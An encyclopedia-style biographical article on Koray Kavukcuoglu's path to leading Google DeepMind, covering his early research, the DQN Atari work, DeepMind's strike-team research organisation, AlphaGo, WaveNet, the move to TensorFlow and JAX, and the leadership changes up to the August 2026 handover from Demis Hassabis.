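# Koray Kavukcuoglu as DeepMind's head of research

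## How Kavukcuoglu became DeepMind's head of research

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a Turkish-born computer scientist who has run Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory, since August 2026. He joined its predecessor, the London company DeepMind, when it was a small start-up, and started its deep learning team. Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, which learn features (the patterns that matter for a task) from raw data such as pixels or sound. He rose to Director of Research and then Vice President (VP) of Research. He never held the title "head of research", which is shorthand for those two posts.

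### The start-up he joined

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. In *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation*, Hassabis (2019) remembered it as a "tiny start-up working in a very unfashionable area". The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as humans, and they expected the study of the brain to help. According to Google DeepMind, the laboratory drew on machine learning, neuroscience, engineering, mathematics and simulation from the start.

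Hassabis took the same idea to investors. In an early talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference that the billionaire Peter Thiel funded, he said that the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep and that AI researchers should copy it. According to *DeepMind and Google*, he really needed a minute with Thiel, whose investment he wanted. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

DeepMind became known for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. Kavukcuoglu's background was in deep learning. In interview extracts in St. Cloud State University's *The Deep Mind of Dennis Hassabis* (2015), Hassabis credits the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton with reviving that field in 2006, and calls reinforcement learning "equally important".

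### From aerospace engineering to learned features

Kavukcuoglu first studied aerospace engineering at Middle East Technical University in Ankara, earning a bachelor's degree in 1999 and a master's in 2003, and worked for about four years at Roketsan, a Turkish rocket and missile maker, according to T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*. He then moved to New York University to study computer science under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun's laboratory page at NYU lists him as a master's student from 2005 to 2007 and a doctoral student from 2007 to 2010. Cengiz's *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, a Turkish newspaper-style profile, dates the master's degree two years earlier but agrees that he finished the doctorate in 2010. It also lists internships at Siemens, NEC Laboratories America and, in the summer of 2010, Google.

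His thesis, *Learning feature hierarchies for object recognition* (2010), was about getting a computer to find useful features in images without labels. He started from sparse coding, which describes each image with a few elements from a large set. Finding the best description of each image is slow, so he trained a fast function to predict it. That made it practical to stack the method in layers, and he tested the result on objects, handwritten digits and pedestrians.

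After the doctorate he became a research scientist at NEC Laboratories in Princeton, where he helped apply the same idea to language. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011), on which he was fifth of six authors, describes a single neural network architecture used for several tasks, such as labelling parts of speech and picking out names. The system learned its own features from large amounts of mostly unlabelled text, whereas earlier systems relied on features that experts had designed for each task. He also worked on Torch7, a software environment for machine learning, and Idiap's *Publications of Koray Kavukcuoglu* lists a 2011 workshop paper on it.

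### When he arrived

Most sources date his arrival at DeepMind to 2012. Albergotti (2025) writes in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, for the news site Semafor, that he joined that year as a researcher, and T-VINE and Cengiz agree. These accounts may all come from one online CV. Albergotti's article also dates Google's purchase of DeepMind to 2010 in one passage and 2014 in another, so its dates are not wholly reliable.

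The best-supported year for Kavukcuoglu's arrival at DeepMind is 2012, probably towards its end. IQ.wiki's *Koray Kavukcuoglu* instead gives 2014, which is certainly wrong, because a DeepMind paper from December 2013 lists him with a deepmind.com address. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which may explain the error. In August 2026 memos to staff, included in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai writes that Kavukcuoglu has been at DeepMind for 13 years, and Hassabis writes that the two have worked together for "over 13 years". Taken literally, that points to late 2012 or the first half of 2013.

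### What starting the deep learning team meant

Pichai credits Kavukcuoglu with starting the deep learning team, and *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, a Google company biography, also names him as the team's founder. Neither source gives a date or lists the first members. The purpose of such a team is easier to establish, because reinforcement learning then had a gap that closely matched his earlier work.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that most successful reinforcement learning on images or speech still relied on hand-crafted features, which a simple linear formula turned into decisions. A system's quality therefore depended on how well an engineer had chosen those features. This was a serious obstacle for DeepMind, which wanted one program to learn many tasks, because someone would have to choose new features for each task, whereas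 deep networks could learn them.

Combining the two methods was risky, however. Two decades earlier, a program called TD-Gammon had used a small neural network to learn to play backgammon at a superhuman level, but attempts to repeat the success in chess, Go and checkers had gone less well. Researchers had also shown that a network's estimates could diverge instead of settling when it learned this way. Most of the field had gone back to linear methods.

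The 2013 paper attributes the trouble to differences between deep learning and reinforcement learning. Most successes in deep learning had relied on large sets of hand-labelled examples, whereas a reinforcement learner gets a single number as its reward, often thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Deep learning methods also generally assume that examples are independent and come from a fixed source, but in a game each moment closely resembles the last, and the player meets different situations as it improves.

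### DQN, the deep Q-network

DeepMind's answer was DQN, a program that learned to play games from the pixels on the screen. The games were made for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and 1980s. Besides the pixels, DQN received the changes in score, a signal when a game ended, and the set of possible joystick actions. It had no access to the game's internal state and no description of the rules.

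The system first converted each colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels to a grey image of 84 by 84. A single image does not show which way a ball is travelling, so the network took the last four images as input. Two layers of filters picked out visual patterns, another layer of 256 units combined them, and the network output one number for each available action, of which there were 4 to 18 depending on the game. The paper's citations for the type of unit in these layers include a 2009 paper that Kavukcuoglu wrote with LeCun and two other members of the New York laboratory.

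Each output number, written Q(s, a), is the predicted total reward for taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible from then on. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay. The program usually picks the action with the highest Q, but sometimes picks a random one to keep exploring.

Nobody can supply the correct values of Q in advance. The training relies on a rule, the Bellman equation, that correct values must obey: the value of an action equals the reward it brings at once plus the discounted value of the best action available next. After each move the program can therefore compute a target,

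y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between y and Q(s, a). Suppose the network predicted 8 for a move, the move earned 1 point, the best next action has a predicted value of 10, and γ is 0.99. The target is 10.9, and the weights shift so that the prediction rises.

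The weakness is that the network generates its own targets, so they change as it learns. Its current weights also determine which experiences it gets next. If moving left appears best at some point, the program soon has examples only from the left-hand side of the screen, and a bad estimate can reinforce itself.

Experience replay steadies this process. The program stores each step (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation) in a memory of the most recent million frames. Each update uses 32 steps drawn at random from that memory instead of the step just played. The program therefore no longer learns from neighbouring frames in sequence, can reuse one experience in many updates, and trains on a mix of its past ways of playing. Mnih and his co-authors had no mathematical guarantee that the method would converge, but they saw no divergence in any experiment.

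They trained the network separately on seven games, for ten million frames each, with the same design and settings for all but Space Invaders. In that game, the program processed every third frame instead of every fourth, because the blinking lasers were invisible at the usual interval. The average scores are below. The human figure is an expert's median score after about two hours of play on each game.

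| Game | Best earlier learning method (average score) | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the expert on three games. The paper claims the best result among programs on only six of the seven games, because an evolutionary method had scored higher on Space Invaders in its best single playthrough. DQN was far behind the expert on Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which Mnih and his co-authors attributed to those games needing long-term strategies.

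In February 2015 *Nature* published a larger study, with 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them. On more than half, it reached more than 75 per cent of a professional tester's level, on a scale where random play is 0 and the tester is 100. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the brick wall and bounce the ball around behind it. Switching off experience replay made performance much worse, which is the most direct evidence that replay mattered.

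Kumaran and Hassabis present replay as an idea from neuroscience, and compare it to the way the brain's hippocampus rapidly reactivates recent experiences during rest. Hassabis had said much the same at the Singularity Summit. The 2013 paper doesn't make this comparison, and for replay it cites a 1993 report by Long-Ji Lin on reinforcement learning for robots. Neuroscience may have drawn DeepMind's attention to the technique, which already existed in machine learning.

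Kavukcuoglu is second of the seven authors on the 2013 paper, after Volodymyr Mnih and before David Silver, and he is second again on the *Nature* paper. Pichai wrote in his memo that Kavukcuoglu "led the way" on DQN. The author order is consistent with a central role in the research, but it doesn't show how much of the idea was his, and the 2013 paper has no statement of who did what. In an autumn 2015 interview with RE.WORK, a conference organiser, he described the goal as a general-purpose agent that could learn a wide range of tasks, from raw pixels to actions. Asked what had driven recent progress in deep learning, he put computing power first, saying "More is more when it comes to neural networks." By then his colleagues had built a version of DQN that trained on many machines in parallel, and were applying the method to recommendations inside Google.

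*Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, describes going from pixels to actions as a major achievement and notes that some Atari games remained difficult for a long time. A 2020 paper reported success on 57 games, using an additional controller to manage the learning.

### His titles, and the gap before 2018

The documents that carry his titles are scattered, and a few lack dates of their own. In order, they give this sequence:

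- Autumn 2015: research scientist, in the RE.WORK interview.
- May 2018: Director of Research. Kim (2018), in *From Generative Models to Generative Agents*, posted a biography with this title a week after Kavukcuoglu spoke at ICLR, a machine learning conference.
- September 2019: Director of Research, in the episode notes of DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019).
- December 2019: VP of Research, in the post by Hassabis on DeepMind's tenth year.
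- 2022: VP of Research & Technology, in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Koray Kavukcuoglu FREng*. The year is that of his election as a Fellow, according to T-VINE.
- April 2023: VP of Research at Google DeepMind, the unit that Google formed that month by merging DeepMind with Google Brain. The support is indirect: Google's undated biography has this as his post before chief technology officer.
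- 2024: chief technology officer (CTO) of Google DeepMind, on the speaker page Google I/O's *Koray Kavukcuoglu* for that year's developer conference.
- June 2025: Google's chief AI architect, while remaining CTO, as Albergotti reported from a memo by Pichai.
- August 2026: Senior Vice President of Google DeepMind, in Pichai's announcement of the handover from Hassabis.

The entry for April 2023 is the weakest. DeepMind's staff already used the name "Google DeepMind" in 2015, and Google's biography also says the deep learning team was founded at "Google DeepMind", so the name alone does not date the title to the months after the merger.

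No available document records his appointment as Director of Research. He was still a research scientist in the RE.WORK interview of autumn 2015 and was Director by May 2018, so he was appointed sometime in those roughly two and a half years. According to the biography that Kim posted, he led the deep learning team before becoming Director, but it gives no dates for either post. He was probably promoted to VP between September and December 2019, or a little earlier if the podcast notes were out of date, in a year when Hassabis was formalising DeepMind's leadership team.

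## How DeepMind's research teams were organized

Outsiders knew little about how DeepMind's researchers worked together until April 2017, when Madhumita Murgia described it in the *Financial Times*. Hassabis explained the system to the newspaper. Sam Shead summarised her article for Business Insider, and *A Peek at the DeepMind Research Process* (Murrell, 2017) quoted the main points. At the time, Kavukcuoglu was either still a research scientist or the new Director of Research.

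### Four groups and a review every two months

DeepMind divided its researchers into four main groups. One worked on neuroscience, and another, called "frontiers", reportedly consisted of physicists and mathematicians who tested some of the most futuristic theories in AI. Murrell doesn't name the other two. They may have been deep learning and reinforcement learning, since *DeepMind moves to TensorFlow* (Kavukcuoglu, 2016) describes research that ran "from deep learning and reinforcement learning to systems neuroscience". But that is a list of fields, and the groups may not have matched it.

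The laboratory was growing quickly. Business Insider's *The 21 smartest AI scientists working at Google DeepMind* (2016) put the total staff at about 200 in March 2016. A year later, Hassabis said the laboratory had 250 scientists, not counting other staff.

Researchers reported their progress every two months, and team leaders used those reports to allocate resources. Projects that were going well could therefore gain support, and stalled ones could lose it, without waiting for an annual budget. Kavukcuoglu led the deep learning team before he became Director, so he was probably among the leaders who made these decisions, although Murrell does not name any of them.

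The four groups probably did not cover everyone. DeepMind's *2017* (2017), a review of the year, mentions an established technical safety team, which worked on keeping future systems reliable and under human control. In October 2017 the company started DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit on the social effects of AI, with outside fellows such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Its health staff supplied the Streams app to four hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service.

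### How an idea became a strike team

The research groups had no end date. Hassabis told the *Financial Times* that DeepMind's scientists were there to "let their creativity run riot". DeepMind also set up strike teams, each for a particular task and a limited time.

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby published a biography of Hassabis in 2026. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, DeepMind would suspend open-ended research at a chosen moment and move everyone onto a single shared codebase to work toward a defined outcome. Researchers who each keep their own version of a program can explore different ideas, but their improvements are hard to combine. With one codebase, the whole team can use each improvement and test it against the same goal.

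Together with the two-month reports, this suggests a typical path:

1. Researchers in a standing group try out an idea on a small scale.
2. They report the results at the next review.
3. If the results are promising, team leaders assign more people and computing power.
4. Once there is a concrete goal to aim for, a strike team forms and its members put other research aside.
5. When the team reaches the goal, or the leaders give up on it, its members move to other work.

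The reports and the temporary teams are documented, but this order is a reconstruction, and not every project need have followed it.

### AlphaGo

Hassabis's example of a strike team was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. The goal was easy to state but very hard to reach. In a talk published in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby explained the difficulty by counting moves. The first player can choose any of 361 points on the board and the second any of the remaining 360, so the first three moves alone allow more than 46 million sequences. A computer therefore cannot simply check every possible game.

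AlphaGo needed several kinds of expertise. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes "policy networks", which select promising moves, and "value networks", which estimate who is winning. A search procedure used both networks to look ahead only along the more promising lines of play. The program won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil.

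The paper has 20 authors and two addresses, DeepMind's in London and Google's headquarters in California, so the project included people from outside DeepMind.

It published these results in January 2016. That March, AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world number one, in Wuzhen, and DeepMind retired it from competition. In October the researchers published AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned the game without studying any human games.

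The author lists give a rough picture of how the team changed. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) lists 17 authors, ten of whom were also on the 2016 paper. The other ten from 2016, including Kavukcuoglu, are not listed. The seven new authors include Fan Hui, the champion whom the first version of AlphaGo had beaten.

By December 2017 the AlphaGo team was working on what DeepMind called "the next set of grand challenges". Two of its members, Aja Huang and Laurent Sifre, later co-wrote *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), which presented AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. The "limited time" of a strike team could be long, since AlphaGo's lasted at least 21 months, or about ten rounds of review. A core group stayed while others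 joined and left.

### AlphaFold and the decision to continue

DeepMind could not settle every question about resources through progress reports. Mallaby describes a dispute over AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. After two years it was the best such system in the world, and the team's head wanted to declare success and move on. Hassabis wanted predictions accurate enough to help design medicines, which the team's head considered impossible.

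Hassabis sat in on the scientists' meetings to see how easily they came up with new ideas. The ideas came easily, which he took to mean that many approaches remained, so he continued the project under a new leader. By 2020 the team had succeeded, and the work later earned Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

In this case the supply of fresh ideas mattered more than the latest results, and Hassabis, the chief executive, made the decision himself. The story is persuasive partly because it ended well, but it doesn't show how often a lively discussion led nowhere. Hassabis also let projects lapse. Four people told reporters that he surprised staff by not prioritising a years-long effort to apply AI to financial trading, which eventually disbanded.

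A team could also continue long after its original goal, as AlphaFold's did. In 2026, The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had broken up the team. Most of the original authors had moved to other projects within the previous year. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's science work, told the newspaper that the strategy of the last nine years had been to give every project a concrete goal, and that it "has evolved". That dates the strategy to 2017, the year of Murgia's article, although Kohli may have meant only the science projects.

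### WaveNet, from prototype to product

WaveNet took a different route, from a research result to a Google product. DeepMind presented it in 2016 as a neural network that generates speech by producing the sound wave directly. A digital recording is a long series of numbers, called samples, often 16,000 for each second of speech. WaveNet predicts each sample from the ones before it:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

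where x₁ is the first sample, x_T is the last, and each factor is the probability of one sample given all the earlier ones. The network has to finish one sample before it can start the next. At 16,000 samples a second, a single second of speech takes 16,000 steps in sequence.

DeepMind described WaveNet's speech as better and more realistic than that of existing techniques, but gave no listening scores in its review of 2017. The prototype needed too much computing power for consumer products. Over the next 12 months, DeepMind's teams built Parallel WaveNet, which produces many audio samples at once and runs 1,000 times faster than the prototype. In October 2017, DeepMind announced that the new model was generating Google Assistant's US English and Japanese voices.

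A year is about six review periods, so the project kept its support for some time before it was fast enough to use. It is unclear whether DeepMind ever made it a formal strike team.

### Shared software

On 29 April 2016, Kavukcuoglu announced that DeepMind would use TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, for all its future research. The announcement is the clearest documented example of his role in DeepMind's working methods. TensorFlow supplies the standard parts of a neural network program, including the calculations that adjust the network's weights, so researchers don't have to write them themselves. Using the same tools also makes it easier to move researchers between projects.

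Until then DeepMind had mainly used Torch7, an environment Kavukcuoglu had helped develop before he joined. It had used Torch7 for "nearly four years", so it started in 2012, around the time he probably arrived. He may well have brought Torch7 with him, although he does not say so in his post. DeepMind's researchers also contributed to the software, and some were core maintainers of important components.

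DeepMind moved from Torch7 to TensorFlow after a six-month trial, in which it rewrote more than a dozen projects in TensorFlow to learn its strengths and drawbacks. In the post announcing the move, Kavukcuoglu praised Torch7 for its flexibility and speed, but expected TensorFlow to let DeepMind work at a much larger scale and a faster pace. He signed the post as a research scientist, so he was already speaking for the whole laboratory on a technical matter before he had a director's title, though it is unclear from the post who made the final decision.

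The next change was more gradual. Budden and Hessel (2020), in *Using JAX to accelerate our research*, reported that DeepMind's researchers had widely adopted JAX, another Google library, over the previous year. JAX takes an ordinary mathematical function and turns it into a new one. Suppose a researcher writes the error of a very simple model as

L(w) = (wx − y)²,

where x is the input, y is the correct answer and w is the weight to learn. One JAX command, grad, produces the function for the slope, 2x(wx − y). With w = 2, x = 3 and y = 5, the error is 1 and the slope is 6, so training should lower w. A second command, vmap, makes a function written for one example work on a whole batch. Others spread the work over several processors or compile the program to run faster on specialised chips. Researchers could therefore test a new idea in a few lines and then run it at scale without being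 experts in high-performance computing.

JAX also made it easier to carry work from one project to the next. Budden and Hessel wrote that breakthroughs regularly changed the direction of entire teams, so DeepMind's engineers turned the most useful parts of each project's code into tested libraries that researchers could adopt separately. Haiku, for building neural networks, had hundreds of users across DeepMind and Google. RLax provided components for reinforcement learning, and Optax provided training methods. The engineers kept the designs close to those of DeepMind's older TensorFlow libraries to make it easier to switch to JAX.

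According to passages from Mallaby's biography quoted in *Book review*, on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged the work of their rival OpenAI as led by engineering, "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer adds that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as they grow and train on more data, and fell behind for a while as a result. DeepMind's investment in tools shows that it valued engineers who helped its scientists try new ideas, so the criticism applies more narrowly to its reluctance to treat sheer scale as a route to better AI.

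### Kavukcuoglu in the podcast and the author lists

DeepMind presented Kavukcuoglu as a guide to its whole research programme in its September 2019 podcast. In the episode "Towards the future", he showed the presenter, the mathematician Hannah Fry, around the headquarters and its research. According to DeepMind's notes, he described the work towards a general-purpose system that could learn to solve a broad range of problems "without being taught how".

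He also appeared in the episode on StarCraft II, where DeepMind listed David Silver and Oriol Vinyals as lead researchers and Kavukcuoglu as Director of Research. This suggests that others ran the individual projects while his job extended across them. When he returned to the podcast in November 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described the earlier period as one of "specialized breakthroughs" such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold. That fits the laboratory's practice of giving each strike team a narrow target, even though its long-term aim was general.

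His place in the author lists of the major papers suggests a similar role. He is 18th of the 20 authors on the 2016 AlphaGo paper, just before Thore Graepel and Hassabis. On the AlphaStar paper he is again near the end, followed by Hassabis, Chris Apps and Silver. In this field the last places often go to senior researchers who supervised or advised. An early version of the AlphaStar paper marks equal contributors with asterisks, including Apps and Silver but not Kavukcuoglu or Hassabis. He had been second author on the DQN papers. However, a supervisor may also do a good deal of the technical work.

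### Where the strike-team model came from

Hassabis most likely designed the strike-team model. He explained it to the *Financial Times* in 2017, and Mallaby says in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 655* (2026) that this "top-down" method came from video games. Hassabis had worked in games since his teens and later founded a studio, Elixir. Programmers, artists and designers have to finish a game together, much as AlphaGo's researchers had to produce one program that could win a match.

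Mallaby says that Hassabis ruined his company Elixir by demanding more advanced technology than his engineers could deliver, and presents the test Hassabis used on AlphaFold as a way to avoid repeating that mistake.

Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and interviewed about a hundred other people. But a biography centers on its subject, so colleagues who turned the idea into a working routine may get less credit than they deserve. Kavukcuoglu could be one of them, but neither Mallaby's interviews nor the 2017 account credits him with the model.

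DeepMind stopped being a separate laboratory with the merger of April 2023. In its announcement, Google DeepMind called for greater speed, closer collaboration and simpler decision-making. Its leaders later used the strike-team approach for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

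## How he shared the leadership with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

### The leadership team of December 2019

In a post on 5 December 2019, as DeepMind entered its tenth year, Hassabis described who would lead the laboratory in its second decade. He wanted it to remain the best place in the world for fundamental breakthroughs in AI, and to do its research thoughtfully and responsibly. He wrote that Kavukcuoglu, the VP of Research, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, led much of that work.

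Hassabis did not say how Ibrahim and Kavukcuoglu divided the task, but judging by their careers, Kavukcuoglu probably ran the science while Ibrahim ran the rest of the company. Ibrahim had started at Intel as an engineer and become chief of staff to its chief executive. She then held senior posts at the investment firm Kleiner Perkins and the online education company Coursera, and joined DeepMind in April 2018. Kavukcuoglu had risen through research, and Hassabis introduced him as a key contributor to many of DeepMind's biggest breakthroughs.

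The post also announced that Mustafa Suleyman was leaving for Google. Suleyman had started DeepMind's work with doctors and nurses, and its collaborations with Google on projects such as data-centre energy and phone batteries. Hassabis named no successor for this work, but he credited Kavukcuoglu with both the research and the "deployment" of the speech system WaveNet. Kavukcuoglu therefore already had experience of turning research into products.

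Of the three founders, only Hassabis and Legg remained. Hassabis was still chief executive and still stepped into individual projects, as he had when he continued AlphaFold against the advice of the team's head. He mentioned Legg only in passing, as "our Chief Scientist".

### What Legg did as chief scientist

As DeepMind's chief scientist, Shane Legg spent much of his time on hiring and on deciding where the company, then about 400 people, should focus next, rather than on running its research. He also led its work on AI safety, including a "big red button" for stopping a system that behaves in ways people don't want. The fullest early description of his job is a January 2017 article by Sam Shead of Business Insider, which survives in NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*.

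Choosing what to work on is also a large part of a research director's job. It is uncertain whether Kavukcuoglu was already Director of Research by then, so Shead may have been describing duties that Legg later handed to Kavukcuoglu or already shared with him.

Legg's part in hiring gave him a lasting influence on the kind of researcher DeepMind employed. He told TIME in September 2023 that he would often talk to applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and its possible risks, to "see how they react to it". Many found the subject "completely bonkers". He wanted people who were comfortable thinking beyond the current state of the art. Ibrahim told the magazine that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

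Legg had been chief scientist since DeepMind's founding, according to TIME, and had led the technical safety team for AGI. He had long believed that the team's work was urgent. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent, and he still held that view in 2023.

### Who managed the safety teams

By 2024 other people were leading the safety work day to day. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary the main team published that August, lists Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr as leaders. Legg was their "executive sponsor", a role that usually means backing a team among senior managers without running it. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* gives the same list and traces the team to two earlier teams, Alignment and Scalable Alignment.

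Dragan also headed the larger safety organisation that the team belonged to. Another of its groups, Gemini Safety, worked on safety training for the current Gemini models, and a third studied how to align AI with people who hold different values. The main team had 30 to 50 members, depending on who was counted.

No known public source shows any of these teams reporting to Kavukcuoglu while he was head of research or chief technology officer. The documents connect the teams with Legg and Dragan but do not name the executive to whom Dragan reported. Neither his title nor these documents establish whether Kavukcuoglu managed the safety research or had any authority over it.

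The safety researchers had to work with people under him. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explained in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team had once avoided Gemini's immediate safety problems because these took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team now worked closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into released models. Work on severe risks had also spread to many teams across Google, which makes a single line of command less likely.

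### The merger of April 2023

Google Brain, which Jeff Dean co-founded in 2011, had for years studied AI separately from DeepMind. The success of OpenAI's ChatGPT caught Google off guard, as Cai recounts in the Reuters article *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, and Pichai responded by merging the two groups. Pichai and Hassabis announced the new unit, Google DeepMind, to staff on 20 April 2023.

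According to Pichai's message in Pichai and Hassabis' *Google DeepMind*, Hassabis became chief executive of the unit, in charge of developing Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist and reported to Pichai rather than Hassabis. Dean was to help Hassabis set the direction of AI research and to head the most important technical projects. The first was a series of multimodal models, which handle several kinds of material, such as text and images. These models became Gemini.

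In the message that Google DeepMind published, Hassabis said that Zoubin Ghahramani of Google Brain would join the research leadership and report to Kavukcuoglu. Eli Collins joined Hassabis's own group of senior leaders as VP of Product. Legg's title became chief AGI scientist, according to TIME.

When the two research organisations combined, Ghahramani, a senior figure from Brain, ranked below Kavukcuoglu rather than beside him. Dean, however, stayed outside Kavukcuoglu's chain of command and reported directly to Pichai.

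Hassabis also announced a Scientific Board to "oversee research progress and direction of the unit". Kavukcuoglu would lead it, and its members would come from across the merged organisations. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Legg from DeepMind, and Dean and Ghahramani from Google's side, were to decide the membership over the following days.

This is the clearest formal statement that Kavukcuoglu, not Legg, was responsible for overseeing the research as a whole. Legg had a say in who sat on the board but did not lead it. Six years earlier, Shead had written that one of Legg's main occupations was deciding what DeepMind should focus on.

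Kavukcuoglu's authority still had limits, because Dean and Hassabis were also supposed to set the direction of research. Hassabis did not explain in his message what would happen if the two disagreed with the board, how many members the board would have, or whether it could stop a project. To "oversee" progress might mean controlling people and computing power, as DeepMind's team leaders had done after their two-monthly reports, or only reviewing the work and giving advice.

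### Leading Gemini

Gemini's first technical leads came from both sides of the merger. Dean was from Brain, and Oriol Vinyals had been a lead researcher on DeepMind's StarCraft project. Noam Shazeer joined them later, after Google paid billions of dollars to hire him and a team of his researchers from his start-up.

Above them, responsibility for Gemini moved from Hassabis to Kavukcuoglu. In September 2023 TIME described Hassabis as leading the effort, with help from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. But two people told Cai, for a second Reuters article, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies shortly after starting it that year. Five people said that Kavukcuoglu had taken over supervising model development more than a year before August 2026, which puts the change in mid-2025 at the latest.

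Gemini was a difficult project for the strike-team approach, which depends on one defined goal. AlphaGo's researchers could move on once they reached theirs, but Gemini has no end point. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 and was already working on Gemini 4 the following August. The models also have to serve Google's search engine, its cloud customers and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, so the leaders can't use a single score to decide which improvement matters most.

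Someone therefore has to choose between goals, and because computing power is scarce, choosing one leaves less for the others. Two of Cai's sources said that this shortage and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for important areas such as coding. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a report for Fortune, Nolan (2026) quotes an engineer who dated the neglect of coding to the summer of 2025. Kavukcuoglu was probably supervising model development by then, so the problem fell within his area, though neither Cai nor Nolan blames him personally.

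When Brin wanted AI chips for a team, a researcher hired or an employee moved to another department, he messaged Kavukcuoglu, according to a 2025 profile in The Information, a technology news site. By then, Kavukcuoglu was therefore dealing with requests for people and computing power from outside the laboratory's management.

### A much larger organisation

The laboratory had meanwhile more than doubled in size. The Information put the staff under Hassabis at about 5,600 in March 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. TIME's article supports the lower figure. Legg had started an internal community for people interested in AGI, and in September 2023 its roughly 600 members were about a quarter of all employees, which implies a total of about 2,400.

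The two early figures do not match exactly, since one dates from about the time of the merger and the other from five months later. Both are rounded, and TIME may have counted only part of the merged unit. Either way, most of the growth to 5,600 seems to have come later.

Much of it probably came from transfers within Google. Woo explains in *Google DeepMind's Expanding Org* that Hassabis took charge of the Gemini chatbot, the AI Studio team, which makes software for developers who build on Gemini, and research teams that had been building AI models elsewhere in the company. Google DeepMind was becoming a product organisation as well as a research laboratory. The main AGI safety team remained small. It had 30 to 50 members in 2024, roughly 0.5 to 2 per cent of the staff, although other people worked on the safety of current products.

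### Two superiors from June 2025

On 11 June 2025 Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, a new title, and a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Kavukcuoglu remained chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, where he still reported to Hassabis. He moved from London to California for the new job.

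His task as architect was to build Gemini into products across Google, so he worked under Hassabis on the models and under Pichai, the head of the company, on their use. He no longer needed to go through Hassabis to reach Pichai. The two jobs were hard to separate because decisions about what a product needs affect how the next model is trained.

Four people told Cai that over the following months some of DeepMind's leaders lost influence, while Kavukcuoglu became the central figure in shaping Gemini. One source with direct knowledge said that even before the move, Kavukcuoglu, not Hassabis, had been the main contact between DeepMind and Google's cloud business. An engineer told Nolan that the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. These sources are anonymous, but their accounts agree with the formal change Pichai made in June.

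### The handover of 5 August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and gave up its daily running. Kavukcuoglu took over as its senior vice president. Dean left Google on the same day to start a company, Discovery Loop, with Vinyals and two other well-known Google researchers.

| | Before the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind; head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company | Chair of Google DeepMind; chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company; head of Isomorphic Labs |
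| Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, under Hassabis; Google's chief AI architect, under Pichai | Senior vice president of Google DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect, under Pichai |
| Dean | Google's chief scientist, under Pichai; a technical lead of Gemini | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |

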